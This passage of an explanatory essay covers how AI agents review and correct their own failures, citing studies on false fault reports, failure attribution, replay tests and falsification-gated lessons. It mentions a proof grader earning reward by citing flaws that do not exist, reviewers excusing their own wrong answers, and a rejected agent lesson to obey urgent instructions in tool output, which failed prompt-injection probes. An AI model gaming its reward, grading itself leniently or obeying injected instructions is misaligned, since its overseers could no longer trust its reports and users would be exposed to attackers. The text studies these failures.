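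The invented 10% is well within the range that researchers have measured. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit designs in the hardware language Verilog, with one correct and one faulty design in each pair. The models saw one design at a time with its specification and could not run it. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. False alarms varied much more, from 1.8% of correct designs for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 28.9% for GPT-5.4 and 58.8% for GPT-4.1. If 5 designs in 100 were faulty, about 74% of Haiku's fault reports would be real, compared with 15% of GPT-5.4's and 8% of GPT-4.1's. Rates for circuit review may not carry over to agent logs, but they show that the share of fault reports that are real can depend heavily on which model does the reviewing.

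Mahmud found that some of the false alarms were based on requirements that were not in the specification, for instance about timing or coding conventions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, report the same for ordinary programs. They sorted the reasons that five older models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. Almost half were claims of faulty logic, often without a testable example, and 14% were based on a requirement that the task did not contain.

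Asking the reviewer again is not much help, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. When Mahmud sampled five verdicts per design from each of three models, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, and majority voting did not improve accuracy. If a second reading had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, keeping only the errors that both readings reported would raise the share of real errors in the invented example from 30% to 77%. Severity ratings are not much help either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reviewers rated 70% of their real findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones.

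### Reviewing without outside evidence

Many loops have no verifier, so the model must judge its own work by rereading it. An early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that this can make answers worse. GPT-4 answered 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems correctly, but only 91.5% after reviewing its answers once and 89.0% after reviewing them twice. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Without the key, the model changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

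Results for newer models are better, though uneven. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction helped on complex tasks both with and without outside sources, though more consistently with them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback and found an overall gain on every benchmark.

The largest gains came on a logic puzzle called SAT, which involves choosing true or false for each variable so that a whole formula is true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of all its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. A model's rereading of its own answers seems most reliable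 when the task has a definite way to check them.

The starting accuracy matters too, for the same reason as in the base-rate example. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, studied eight open models on maths, science and common-sense questions. Without an answer key, the models repaired 10.8% of their initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of their initially correct ones. If those rates stayed fixed, self-review would repair more answers than it broke only if fewer than about 73% of the first answers were right. This may be part of why GPT-4, which started at 95.5%, became less accurate.

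The models that Samanta and colleagues tested became much less able to recognise a correct answer over successive rounds of review. Some of this decline is expected, because a correct answer goes to another round only if the model has already misjudged it.

Models also overlook real failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that a finished code change had solved each of 100 difficult software tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that all eight models it tested on physical tasks were overconfident, even after the task had ended. Models may be especially lenient with their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the odds of accepting a wrong answer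 were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the reviewing model had written it.

The wording of the request partly explains why models both overlook real failures and invent others. Kaddour and colleagues also told agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by almost the same amount for good changes (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so its estimates were lower overall but no better at separating the two. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for bad changes, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

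Asking a model to explain and repair faults can also make it report faults that don't exist. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o only whether a program met its requirement, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in one benchmark. When they also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73%. They asked for the verdict first, which may have contributed to the errors. Mahmud moved the reasoning before the verdict and also told the models to trace the logic step by step. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 points, mainly by reducing false alarms. The new order alone added about 8 points on average, but the instruction alone did not help. It therefore seems sensible to have a reviewer trace what happened before giving a verdict, and to ask for a fix only after the failure has been confirmed.

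A second model's judgment may not be independent once it has read the first model's answer. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) looked at questions that a reviewer could answer correctly alone but that another model had got wrong. After reading the wrong answer, a stronger reviewer gave the right one only 40% of the time, and a weaker reviewer 17%. Choosing between two answers that the models had written separately worked better than review. This suggests that a second model checking an agent's log should see the task and the tool results before it sees the first model's explanation.

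Training can improve a reviewer if it rewards citing real flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. They noticed that the grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low mark while citing flaws that did not exist, so they added a second grader to check whether each cited flaw was real and justified the mark. The average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy, although the second grader also supplied those quality scores.

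### What a report of failure should contain

A failure report should name the episode, the requirement that the agent violated, and the verifier's result. Before the loop acts on the report, a program should confirm that the episode exists and that the verifier returned that result. "No error found" must be an acceptable answer and carry no penalty.

For Monday's taxi claims, the report might cite claim 413 and a clause in the expenses policy against paying for the same journey twice. The verifier would compare the two receipts, find times of 06:50 and 19:20, and return no violation, which would end the review. At the company that pays for only one taxi a day, the report would cite the daily limit, and the verifier would confirm the breach by counting that day's taxi payments. The agent would then have a real failure to learn from. The reviewer therefore needs to see the actual policy.

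Letting reviewers find nothing is not enough to prevent false findings. The models in the board-game experiment could choose no guards, and Mahmud's reviewers could pass a design or abstain. The instruction should also not assume that something went wrong. "Review these runs and report any confirmed violations" is safer than "find the mistakes in these runs". The prompt should state that the list of requirements is complete if that is true. Calling an incomplete list complete would stop the reviewer from raising real problems that nobody had written down.

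The verifier can also be wrong. Mahmud inspected 120 pairs of circuit designs and found that six of the supposedly faulty designs worked exactly like the correct ones. They had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. So a surprising test failure is a reason to examine the test before changing the agent.

An agent that follows this rule will learn nothing from real failures that no verifier covers, and for some kinds of work that could be most of them. Suspected failures are still worth recording, either to show to a person or to add to a list of checks to build. But they should not change how the agent behaves until there is a verifier's result to cite.

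## Finding the cause of a real failure

Suppose the expense agent paid £212 for the hotel bill, which should have come to £200, and a comparison with the bank's exchange rate confirms the mistake. The comparison shows that the failure is real but doesn't explain it, because several causes would produce the same failed check. The agent may have misread the receipt or used the rate for the wrong day, a currency tool may have returned last week's rate, or the policy may never have specified which day's rate to use.

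A pass-or-fail result covers a whole run, so it doesn't show which step caused a failure. A run of 44 steps has at least 44 possible causes, and more if some steps do harm only in combination. A reviewing model will usually name a cause anyway because it is prompted to.

Saying that a run failed because of X means that the agent would have succeeded, or at least succeeded more often, without X. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript cannot establish this, because the reader can't tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. They cite MAST, a catalogue of failure types drawn from 150 traces, which reports that agents often fail to verify their work in successful runs too. An agent that reads only its failed runs would keep finding the missing check and could easily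 mistake it for the cause.

### What an agent wrote about its own failures

*Honest Lying*, by Dixit, Kamal and Oates, examined how an agent explains its failures when it is told only that it failed. It used old public logs in which Reflexion, running on GPT-3.5-turbo, attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks up to 15 times each. Each attempt begins with the task description, so a false belief about the task should be easy to correct.

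To automatically detect memory confabulation, or stored false beliefs, the researchers counted a reflection as confabulated if it failed to name the task's target object, such as a mug.

They also measured how often the agent repeated itself, with a figure they call the Reflection Repetition Rate:

RRR = reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one ÷ (all reflections − 1)

Two reflections are near copies if they score at least 0.85 on a standard text comparison that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent writes five reflections. The second and fifth are new, but the third and fourth repeat the first with a word or two changed. Two of the four reflections after the first are near copies, so the RRR is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The study describes a memory as frozen if its RRR is at least 0.5.

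The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 tasks, and its memory froze on 16 of them. Those 16 took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave.

The researchers then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt. Those tasks had taken seven and eight attempts in the original runs. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The researchers concluded that false notes had slowed the agent on the two tasks, and that it lacked the ability to solve the other 14 with or without memory.

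To fix this, the researchers gave part of the diagnosis to a short program. It searched each trace for actions that produced the message "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent kept repeating, and the model then had to explain those events. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Yet the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, but solved only two tasks.

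Naming the right object is therefore a weak sign that an agent understands its failure. The repair prompt also restated the task and told the model to name exact objects, so the share of correct mentions would probably have risen even if the explanations had stayed wrong. The test can also err in the other direction, since it counts a note such as "I should search the cabinets first" as confabulated even if it is true.

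### Problems with the study

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Its main table lists the original agent as solving none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. But the same table also lists how many attempts each task took, and for 12 of the tasks the number is nine or lower. These numbers add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections, which one would expect if the agent wrote one reflection per failure and stopped when it succeeded. If it did, it solved at least 12 tasks within ten attempts using its supposedly harmful notes, compared with two when the researchers wiped the notes and three with the repair. The study classes ten of those 12 tasks as beyond the agent's ability.

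The tomato case may also be the result of a matching error. The researchers took each target object from the name of a game file and matched it to a numbered entry in the old logs. If the files and log entries were in a different order, the 14 notes could accurately describe a real tomato task. The study reports no check that would rule this out. A mismatch would tend to produce almost no notes naming the right object, whereas a confused agent might name it occasionally. This doesn't prove that a mismatch occurred, but Shinn and colleagues published their logs, so anyone could check by comparing the task stated at the start of each trace with the file name.

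The memory-wiping test depends on the same matching, since it compares old logs with new runs. It also lacks a control, and a fresh run of the unchanged agent would have been a much better comparison. Reflexion's memory is empty on a first attempt, so if the two rescued tasks succeeded on that attempt, the difference must have come from chance or from something else that changed between the runs. If they succeeded on the second attempt, memory could have mattered, but one rerun per task would still be weak evidence.

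The study attributes frozen memory to feedback that gives only a pass or fail, which leaves the agent too little to reason about. It reports frozen rates of 32% on ALFWorld, 82% on a simulated shopping site and 46% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. The rate was 17% on HumanEval, where unit tests identify the failing case. But the rates do not all measure the same thing, because "frozen" for HotpotQA means that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, whether or not it repeated its notes. The 0.059 listed as HotpotQA's average RRR is actually the rate at which the agent corrected its wrong answers.

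With the repair, the average RRR on four HumanEval problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of them immediately and wrote no reflections. Repetition increased on the other two.

In one HumanEval case, the agent wrote nearly the same diagnosis nine times, that its program was not updating the bounds of a search, but never identified the input that caused the problem. This is decent evidence that an agent can get stuck on an inadequate explanation, and it doesn't depend on matching files to logs. The more dramatic claim, that the agent forgot its task 121 times out of 121, should be checked against the logs before anyone relies on it.

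### Giving the diagnosing model more detail

Experiments that vary the feedback on the same task offer better evidence on whether detail helps. *MoMHa* (2026) did this with a proposer that rewrites an agent's harness. On a synthetic text-classification task, the best harness reached 41.0% accuracy when the proposer received only scores, and 57.0% when it received full traces. Adding a written summary to the scores lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 34.9%. The researchers think the summaries hid which of several model calls had failed, so the proposer rewrote too much instead of fixing that call.

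*Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026) found a similar advantage for detailed feedback on two optimisation problems. On one, the system stopped improving by its 20th evaluation when it received only feedback on its solutions, but kept improving when it also received information about how the search had progressed. Neither experiment tested whether the diagnoses were correct, and the extra information could have improved the results in other ways. Still, the results favour giving a proposer the raw tool output and the exact check that failed, rather than another model's summary of them.

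### How well models find the faulty step

Some benchmarks test diagnosis by giving a model the transcript of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure. *AgenTracer* reported that the reasoning models of its time generally scored below 10% on one such benchmark, Who&When (2025). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models did much better but were still far from reliable.

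| Model | Correct step, short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Correct step, long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The scores for long transcripts are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they come from only 28 transcripts, so small differences between models mean little. The same models named the right agent within a team more often, in 57% to 82% of cases, but that is easier because one agent may take many steps.

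Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the internal activations of small open models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step on short transcripts from 12.7% to 47.6%. They conclude that the models' activations contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. That may be right, but a classifier trained on labelled transcripts can also learn patterns in how they were labelled.

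Such regularities can be strong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied simulated airline and retail customer service. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step, regardless of what happened in the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had stopped before finishing, and by convention the label marked the point where they gave up.

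Naagarajan and Streif then replayed the changes each agent had made to the database to check whether any step had made success impossible. They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, though the share ranged from 0% to 87% depending on the agent and the task. On the failures that had such a step, the last-step rule did little better than guessing. Many failures may therefore have no single step to find. For example, an agent that never sends a required email could have sent it at any of several points.

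Researchers can get more certain labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. But an injected error may be recognisable for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs by a text-game agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the injected error in 56% to 59% of them. A simple word classifier, given each step separately and without the task, found the error in all 311.

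Xu and Gao also fine-tuned two small models on the benchmark's labels. The models' scores rose to nearly 100%, then dropped by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary task-related reasoning after the error. In the original data, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, and the models had learned to depend on that stopping point. A diagnosing model trained this way could score high on the benchmark and still misdiagnose real failures. On 55 natural failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time.

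The fault may also lie outside the agent, in an ambiguous specification, an unreliable test or a broken environment. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether models could distinguish these defects from the agent's own errors on software tasks. It measured agreement with human annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best setup, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code and tests, scored 0.83, compared with 0.93 between the humans. Weaker models tended to blame the task and write plausible defences of the agent, which would leave the agent's real errors uncorrected. *Verifying the Verifiers* also notes that an agent learns the wrong lessons if it trains on failures caused by defective tasks as if they were its own errors.

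### Replaying a run with one step changed

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to go back to that step, change it, and see whether the agent now succeeds. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this method. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. A program restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the replacement, then the original agent continues on its own. The program does this five times. It also runs five continuations with the agent's original action as a placebo. For k continuations of each kind,

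causal repair = (successes after the replacement ÷ k) − (successes after the original action ÷ k)

The placebo is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try by chance. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, although nobody had corrected anything. They had already excluded many unstable failures. Of 124 clean failures in the agent's first attempts, only 78 were systematic, meaning that the agent failed again on at least one of two repeat attempts. An agent that tries a fix once and succeeds could easily credit a useless fix.

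In one example from the benchmark, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Different diagnosing models proposed different changes, with these results:

| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
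| Look up an order at step 34 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Look up another order at step 34 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| Change a refund at step 42 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Five continuations can reveal only large effects. If a change made no difference and six of ten runs succeeded, five of those six successes would fall in the five runs with the change about 2% of the time by chance. The same calculation gives about 8% for three successes against none and 50% for one against none, so the +20 is almost no evidence.

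Changes at two different steps appear to have helped in this example. A good replay result therefore shows that a change at a step can rescue the run, but not that the agent first went wrong there. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this limit. For a self-correction loop, a point where the agent can still recover may be nearly as useful as the original mistake, as long as the agent doesn't record one as the other.

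Across 62 failures, the average causal repair was 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 36.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 42.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku averaged 47.4 at a higher setting. There were five failures that no model could repair.

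Agreement between models was a poor substitute for replay. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. A single model's diagnosis can also vary between requests. When asked about every failure twice, GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time.

### Testing rival explanations

An engineer can use the same method to decide between explanations for the hotel bill. Suppose the agent blames a misread receipt in its reflection, while the engineer suspects the currency tool. The engineer builds a simulated copy of the payment system and runs ten continuations for each condition, with the following invented results.

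| Change to the run | Correct payments with the change | Correct payments without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the correct receipt total | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 points |
| Supply the current exchange rate | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | +80 points |

The agent occasionally pays the right amount without help because it notices the old date on the exchange rate and looks up the rate again. A lesson about reading receipts more carefully would not have prevented this failure, since correcting the receipt makes no difference. Correcting the rate makes a large difference, so the fix probably belongs in the currency tool or in a check of the rate's date.

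Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that work together. Suppose the agent had used an old rate and also added a card fee twice. Correcting either error alone would still leave every payment wrong, while correcting both might make nine in ten correct. Testing the errors separately would therefore miss both. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of each correction over every order in which the corrections could be made. Here, whichever correction comes first adds nothing and the second adds 90 percentage points, so each error is assigned an average of 45. The study validated its method only on synthetic cases, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of suspected errors.

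### When a replay can mislead

A replay can help explain the original failure only if it restores the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from an agent benchmark whose tools fail at random. Although the original run and the restored copies started from the same random seed, the copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20%. The saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference.

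The copies agreed in all 24 states, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. To find it, a builder has to compare an unedited replay with the original run. Comparing changed and unchanged continuations is still fair if both start from the same restored state, but that state may differ slightly from the one in the original failure. This test used a fixed program in place of the agent, and the final result never changed. It is still unknown how much such errors affect a real model's behaviour.

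An earlier error may also have damaged the environment. If the agent has overwritten a correct record, correcting its notes will not restore the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt began from a correct code repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of their own earlier work. A replay that changed only what the agent reads would not show that effect.

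A changed action leads to new tool calls that have no stored reply, so replaying stored replies, as ActiveGraph does, is not enough for this kind of test. The builder needs a working copy of the environment, or at least a good simulation. That is fairly easy for a code repository but much harder for a bank, a live website or a conversation with a customer, where it may not be possible to make a confident causal claim.

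A test that takes less compute changes only what the model reads at one decision, without rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this test in a system that improves how an agent manages its context. If the traces alone are not enough to identify the cause, the system keeps everything before the suspected decision fixed, edits the information the model sees there, and compares the model's responses to the original and edited versions. It keeps an explanation only if the evidence separates failed runs from successful ones. The test measures only how that decision changes, not how the final result does.

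Experiments of this kind can also uncover faults in self-review. In one described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, researchers showed models the same wrong claim either as the model's own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 points more often when it seemed to come from another source. The test covered only single claims in maths and logic, so the result may not hold for long traces. Still, a builder could try presenting a trace to the reviewing model as another agent's work.

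### What to record as the cause

The loop should record a diagnosis with its evidence. For the hotel bill, that would be the failed payment, the old exchange rate, and the counts of nine in ten against one in ten. If nobody can run a replay, the loop should record the diagnosis as a hypothesis, along with any other explanations that fit the log. Such a hypothesis, like an unconfirmed failure, is too weak to justify a permanent rule.

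Even a correct diagnosis may be hard to use, because the agent won't have hindsight next time. Canale and Soulis also asked models to watch runs live and replace at most one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points of causal repair when it read the whole run afterwards and knew the run had failed, but only 30.6 when it watched live. Three other models showed no reliable difference between the two conditions. Sol often stepped in early and told the agent to read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

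## Testing a correction before keeping it

Replays showed that the £212 hotel bill came from using an exchange rate from the previous week. Suppose the agent drafts a lesson: "If an exchange rate is not from today, look it up again before paying." The obvious test is to run the hotel bill again with the lesson applied. This time the agent pays £200, and the lesson seems to work.

One successful rerun is weak evidence for keeping the lesson. The agent sometimes pays the right amount without any lesson, as it did in one of the ten unchanged replays. It also wrote the lesson with this bill in view, so the rerun was likely to pass even if the lesson would work badly on other bills. "Always pay £200 for hotel bills" would have passed too. The rerun also covers only one claim, while the lesson will affect every later claim with an old exchange rate, including any where the old rate is the right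 one. Even the false taxi rule passes this kind of test, because a rerun of Monday with the rule in force no longer contains the second payment that the review mistook for an error.

### How often a fix does harm elsewhere

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote rules for themselves, but a separate program controlled which rules lasted. When possible, the program replayed up to three sessions with the kind of failure that had prompted the rule, and up to two "protected" sessions in which something had gone well. It kept the rule if the score for the target failure rose by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in at least one failed session and no score in any session fell by 0.05 or more.

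These replays determined which to keep of 803 rules written by agents built on four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Of those rules, 631 improved results on the failure that had prompted them, but 211 of the 631 (33%) also damaged something that had worked before. All 211 would have been kept if only the original failure had been tested.

The true share could be higher or lower. Testing on only two protected sessions can detect little of the harm a rule does. But the program also compared each replay with the original session, not with a second run without the rule. It had chosen the protected sessions because they went well, so some would have scored lower on any second run, just as some failed sessions would have scored higher. Chance may account for some of the damage and some of the improvements.

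In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied which lessons do this kind of harm. After each task, their agent summarised what had happened as a free-form lesson. They then compared the agent with and without the lesson on slight variations of the original task, new tasks that called for the same behaviour, similar-looking tasks that called for different behaviour, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped on the new tasks but did harm on the similar-looking ones. They also rated each lesson from 0, for a broad maxim, to 1, for a rule with explicit conditions and exceptions. Broad lessons did substantially more harm on the similar-looking and already solved tasks.

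Errors built up as the agent stored one lesson after another, especially if it kept every lesson that had improved performance on the task it came from. Some harmful lessons stated a sound rule too broadly, and adding a condition could reduce the harm while preserving much of the benefit. The researchers wrote each condition after looking at the failures and then retested on the same cases, so they probably overestimated how well adding conditions works.

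### Writing a lesson that can fail

Tang and colleagues used these findings to build a method called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). It treats a lesson as a hypothesis, which the agent may keep only if it survives an attempt to disprove it. A model must first write the lesson in four parts, h = (c, b, e, v). For the hotel bill, the parts might be as follows.

- The precondition, c: the claim is in a foreign currency and the exchange rate is not dated today.
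- The behaviour change, b: look up the rate again before paying.
- The expected effect, e: whenever the precondition holds, the payment record shows a rate with today's date.
- The verifier, v: a script compares the payment with the amount due under the expenses policy and the bank's rates.

The word "whenever" in the expected effect matters because FGSE counts a test case as a failure if the expected effect is absent, even if the score did not fall. Without "whenever", a claim in pounds would count against the lesson even though the lesson was correctly inactive.

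The model that proposes the lesson also specifies the verifier, so a builder should limit its choice to checkers that already exist. In the experiments, the model specified checkers that came with the benchmarks. Given a free choice, the agent in the taxi case might have picked "no vendor appears twice in one day", and its false rule would have passed.

### Trying to break the lesson

FGSE next applies the lesson to a temporary copy of the agent's state, leaving its permanent memory unchanged. It runs the agent with and without the lesson on the same test cases, called probes. Where the environment allows, both runs use the same random seed so that chance affects them in similar ways.

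By default, the system tests each lesson on 40 probes. Eight are target probes, where the lesson should help because they meet its precondition, though they differ from the original task. Another 16 are falsification probes, which the system selects to break the lesson. Some lie close to the edge of the precondition and some just outside it. Others are decoys that resemble the original task but need different behaviour, or similar tasks that the agent already solves. The last 16 are regression probes, a wider sample of solved tasks on which the lesson must not worsen performance. The system draws probes from past tasks, variations on the original task and cases written by a model, and it discards any that the verifier cannot score reliably.

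For a single probe x, the effect of the lesson is

Δ(x) = score with the lesson − score without it

with scores between 0 and 1. The system then computes three statistics:

G = average of Δ(x) over the target probes

P = falsification probes that the lesson fails ÷ all falsification probes

D = average of max(0, −Δ(x)) over the regression probes

G measures how much the lesson helps where it should. P is the share of hostile cases in which the lesson lowers the score or fails to have its expected effect. D is the average damage to solved tasks. The maximum in the formula for D sets every gain to zero, so an improvement on one solved task cannot offset a loss on another.

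The system commits the lesson to permanent memory only if

G ≥ η and P ≤ δ and D ≤ β

By default, η = 0.03, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, so a lesson must raise the average target score by at least 3 percentage points, fail at most 5% of the falsification probes and lower the score on solved tasks by at most 1 point. There are only 16 falsification probes, so a single failure is 6.25% and a lesson must pass them all. If the verifier gives only a pass or a fail, one newly broken task among the regression probes is also enough to reject the lesson.

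If a lesson helps enough but does too much harm, the system checks whether a narrower precondition would separate the failures from the cases where the lesson works. If so, it narrows the lesson once, builds new probes and repeats the test. It rejects every other lesson that fails to meet a limit.

### The hotel lesson, step by step

The table shows invented results for the exchange-rate lesson, where a payment scores 1 if correct and 0 if not.

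| Probes | Requirement | First version | Narrowed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 new claims with an old exchange rate | G at least 0.03 | Correct payments rise from 1 to 7, so G = 0.75 | Correct payments rise from 1 to 6, so G = 0.625 |
| 16 claims chosen to break the lesson | P at most 0.05 | 3 fail, so P = 0.1875 | None fail, so P = 0 |
| 16 claims already handled correctly | D at most 0.01 | 1 is now wrong, so D = 0.0625 | None are wrong, so D = 0 |
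| Decision | | Narrow | Commit |

The first version helps a great deal but misses two limits. In all four harmful cases, the employee had paid by card, and the policy reimburses card payments at the rate on the card statement, even if that rate is old. The lesson made the agent replace that rate with today's. The narrowed version applies only when no card statement gives a rate. It helps slightly fewer of the target claims and does no measured harm, so the system commits it. If it had failed even one of the 16 new falsification probes, the system would have rejected it, because FGSE narrows a lesson only once.

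Tang and colleagues describe a similar case from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The agent proposed a rule to edit the existing calendar event, instead of creating a new one, whenever a request mentions rescheduling. The rule raised target scores by 10.4 points but failed 3 of 16 falsification probes, some of which asked for a second event or a cancellation. The narrowed rule applied only when the user asked to change the time of an event and exactly one event matched. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the rule passed all 16 new falsification probes.

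Another proposed lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It improved results on several target tasks because the instructions in those tasks were harmless. But it failed 5 of 16 falsification probes, which included prompt injections, and no narrower precondition separated the good cases from the bad, so the system rejected it.

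### What the experiments found

Tang and colleagues tested FGSE with three older models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE solved 39.8% of tasks on WebArena, which uses simulated websites, and completed 78.8% of goals on AppWorld. ACE, a method that keeps revising a playbook of instructions from feedback, reached 26.4% and 68.2% with the same model. FGSE's lead was much smaller over the best web-focused baseline, a method that stores and reuses past web experience. With GPT-4o, FGSE solved 39.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 36.7% for that baseline.

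The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. All the results below use DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Method | WebArena tasks solved | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful committed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| No archive of solved tasks | 38.2% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
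| A model's judgement in place of verifiers | 36.7% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| No falsification probes | 37.4% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Free-form lessons in place of the four parts | 35.6% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| ACE | 26.4% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |

The last three columns have different denominators. Falsification failures are a share of the falsification probes. Regression damage is the average score lost on solved tasks. Harmful updates are the share of committed lessons that lowered scores on held-out tasks, which the agent had not used to form or select lessons.

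The 5.0% and 1.3% cannot describe only the lessons that passed the default test, because passing required no failures in 16 probes and at most 1% damage. Tang and colleagues define both measures for committed and rejected lessons, so the averages may include rejected ones. The 3.6% is more useful for judging what ends up in memory, but it is also uncertain. When broken down by benchmark, the rates of harmful updates range from 1.9% on school maths to 13.1% on questions about long conversations, and ten of the 14 rates are above 3.6%. The paper does not explain how these rates fit with the 3.6% figure.

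The table still shows that without falsification probes, the share of harmful committed updates nearly tripled, while the number of WebArena tasks solved fell only slightly. A builder who watched only the task score could easily miss the increase in harmful updates. In one run with 380 proposed lessons, the system committed 104 and rejected 101 others that had met the requirement for gain. Those 101 failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification probes.

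With a limit of about eight probes, targeted probes exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as randomly chosen ones.

### How many probes are enough

A clean result on 16 probes shows less than it seems to. If a lesson really fails in a share p of such cases, and the probes are independent, its chance of passing n probes without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A lesson that fails 10% of the time has a 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, chance of passing all 16 probes. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the builder needs 59 probes with no failures. This is because a lesson that fails 5% of the time passes n probes in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. After n clean probes, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ n.

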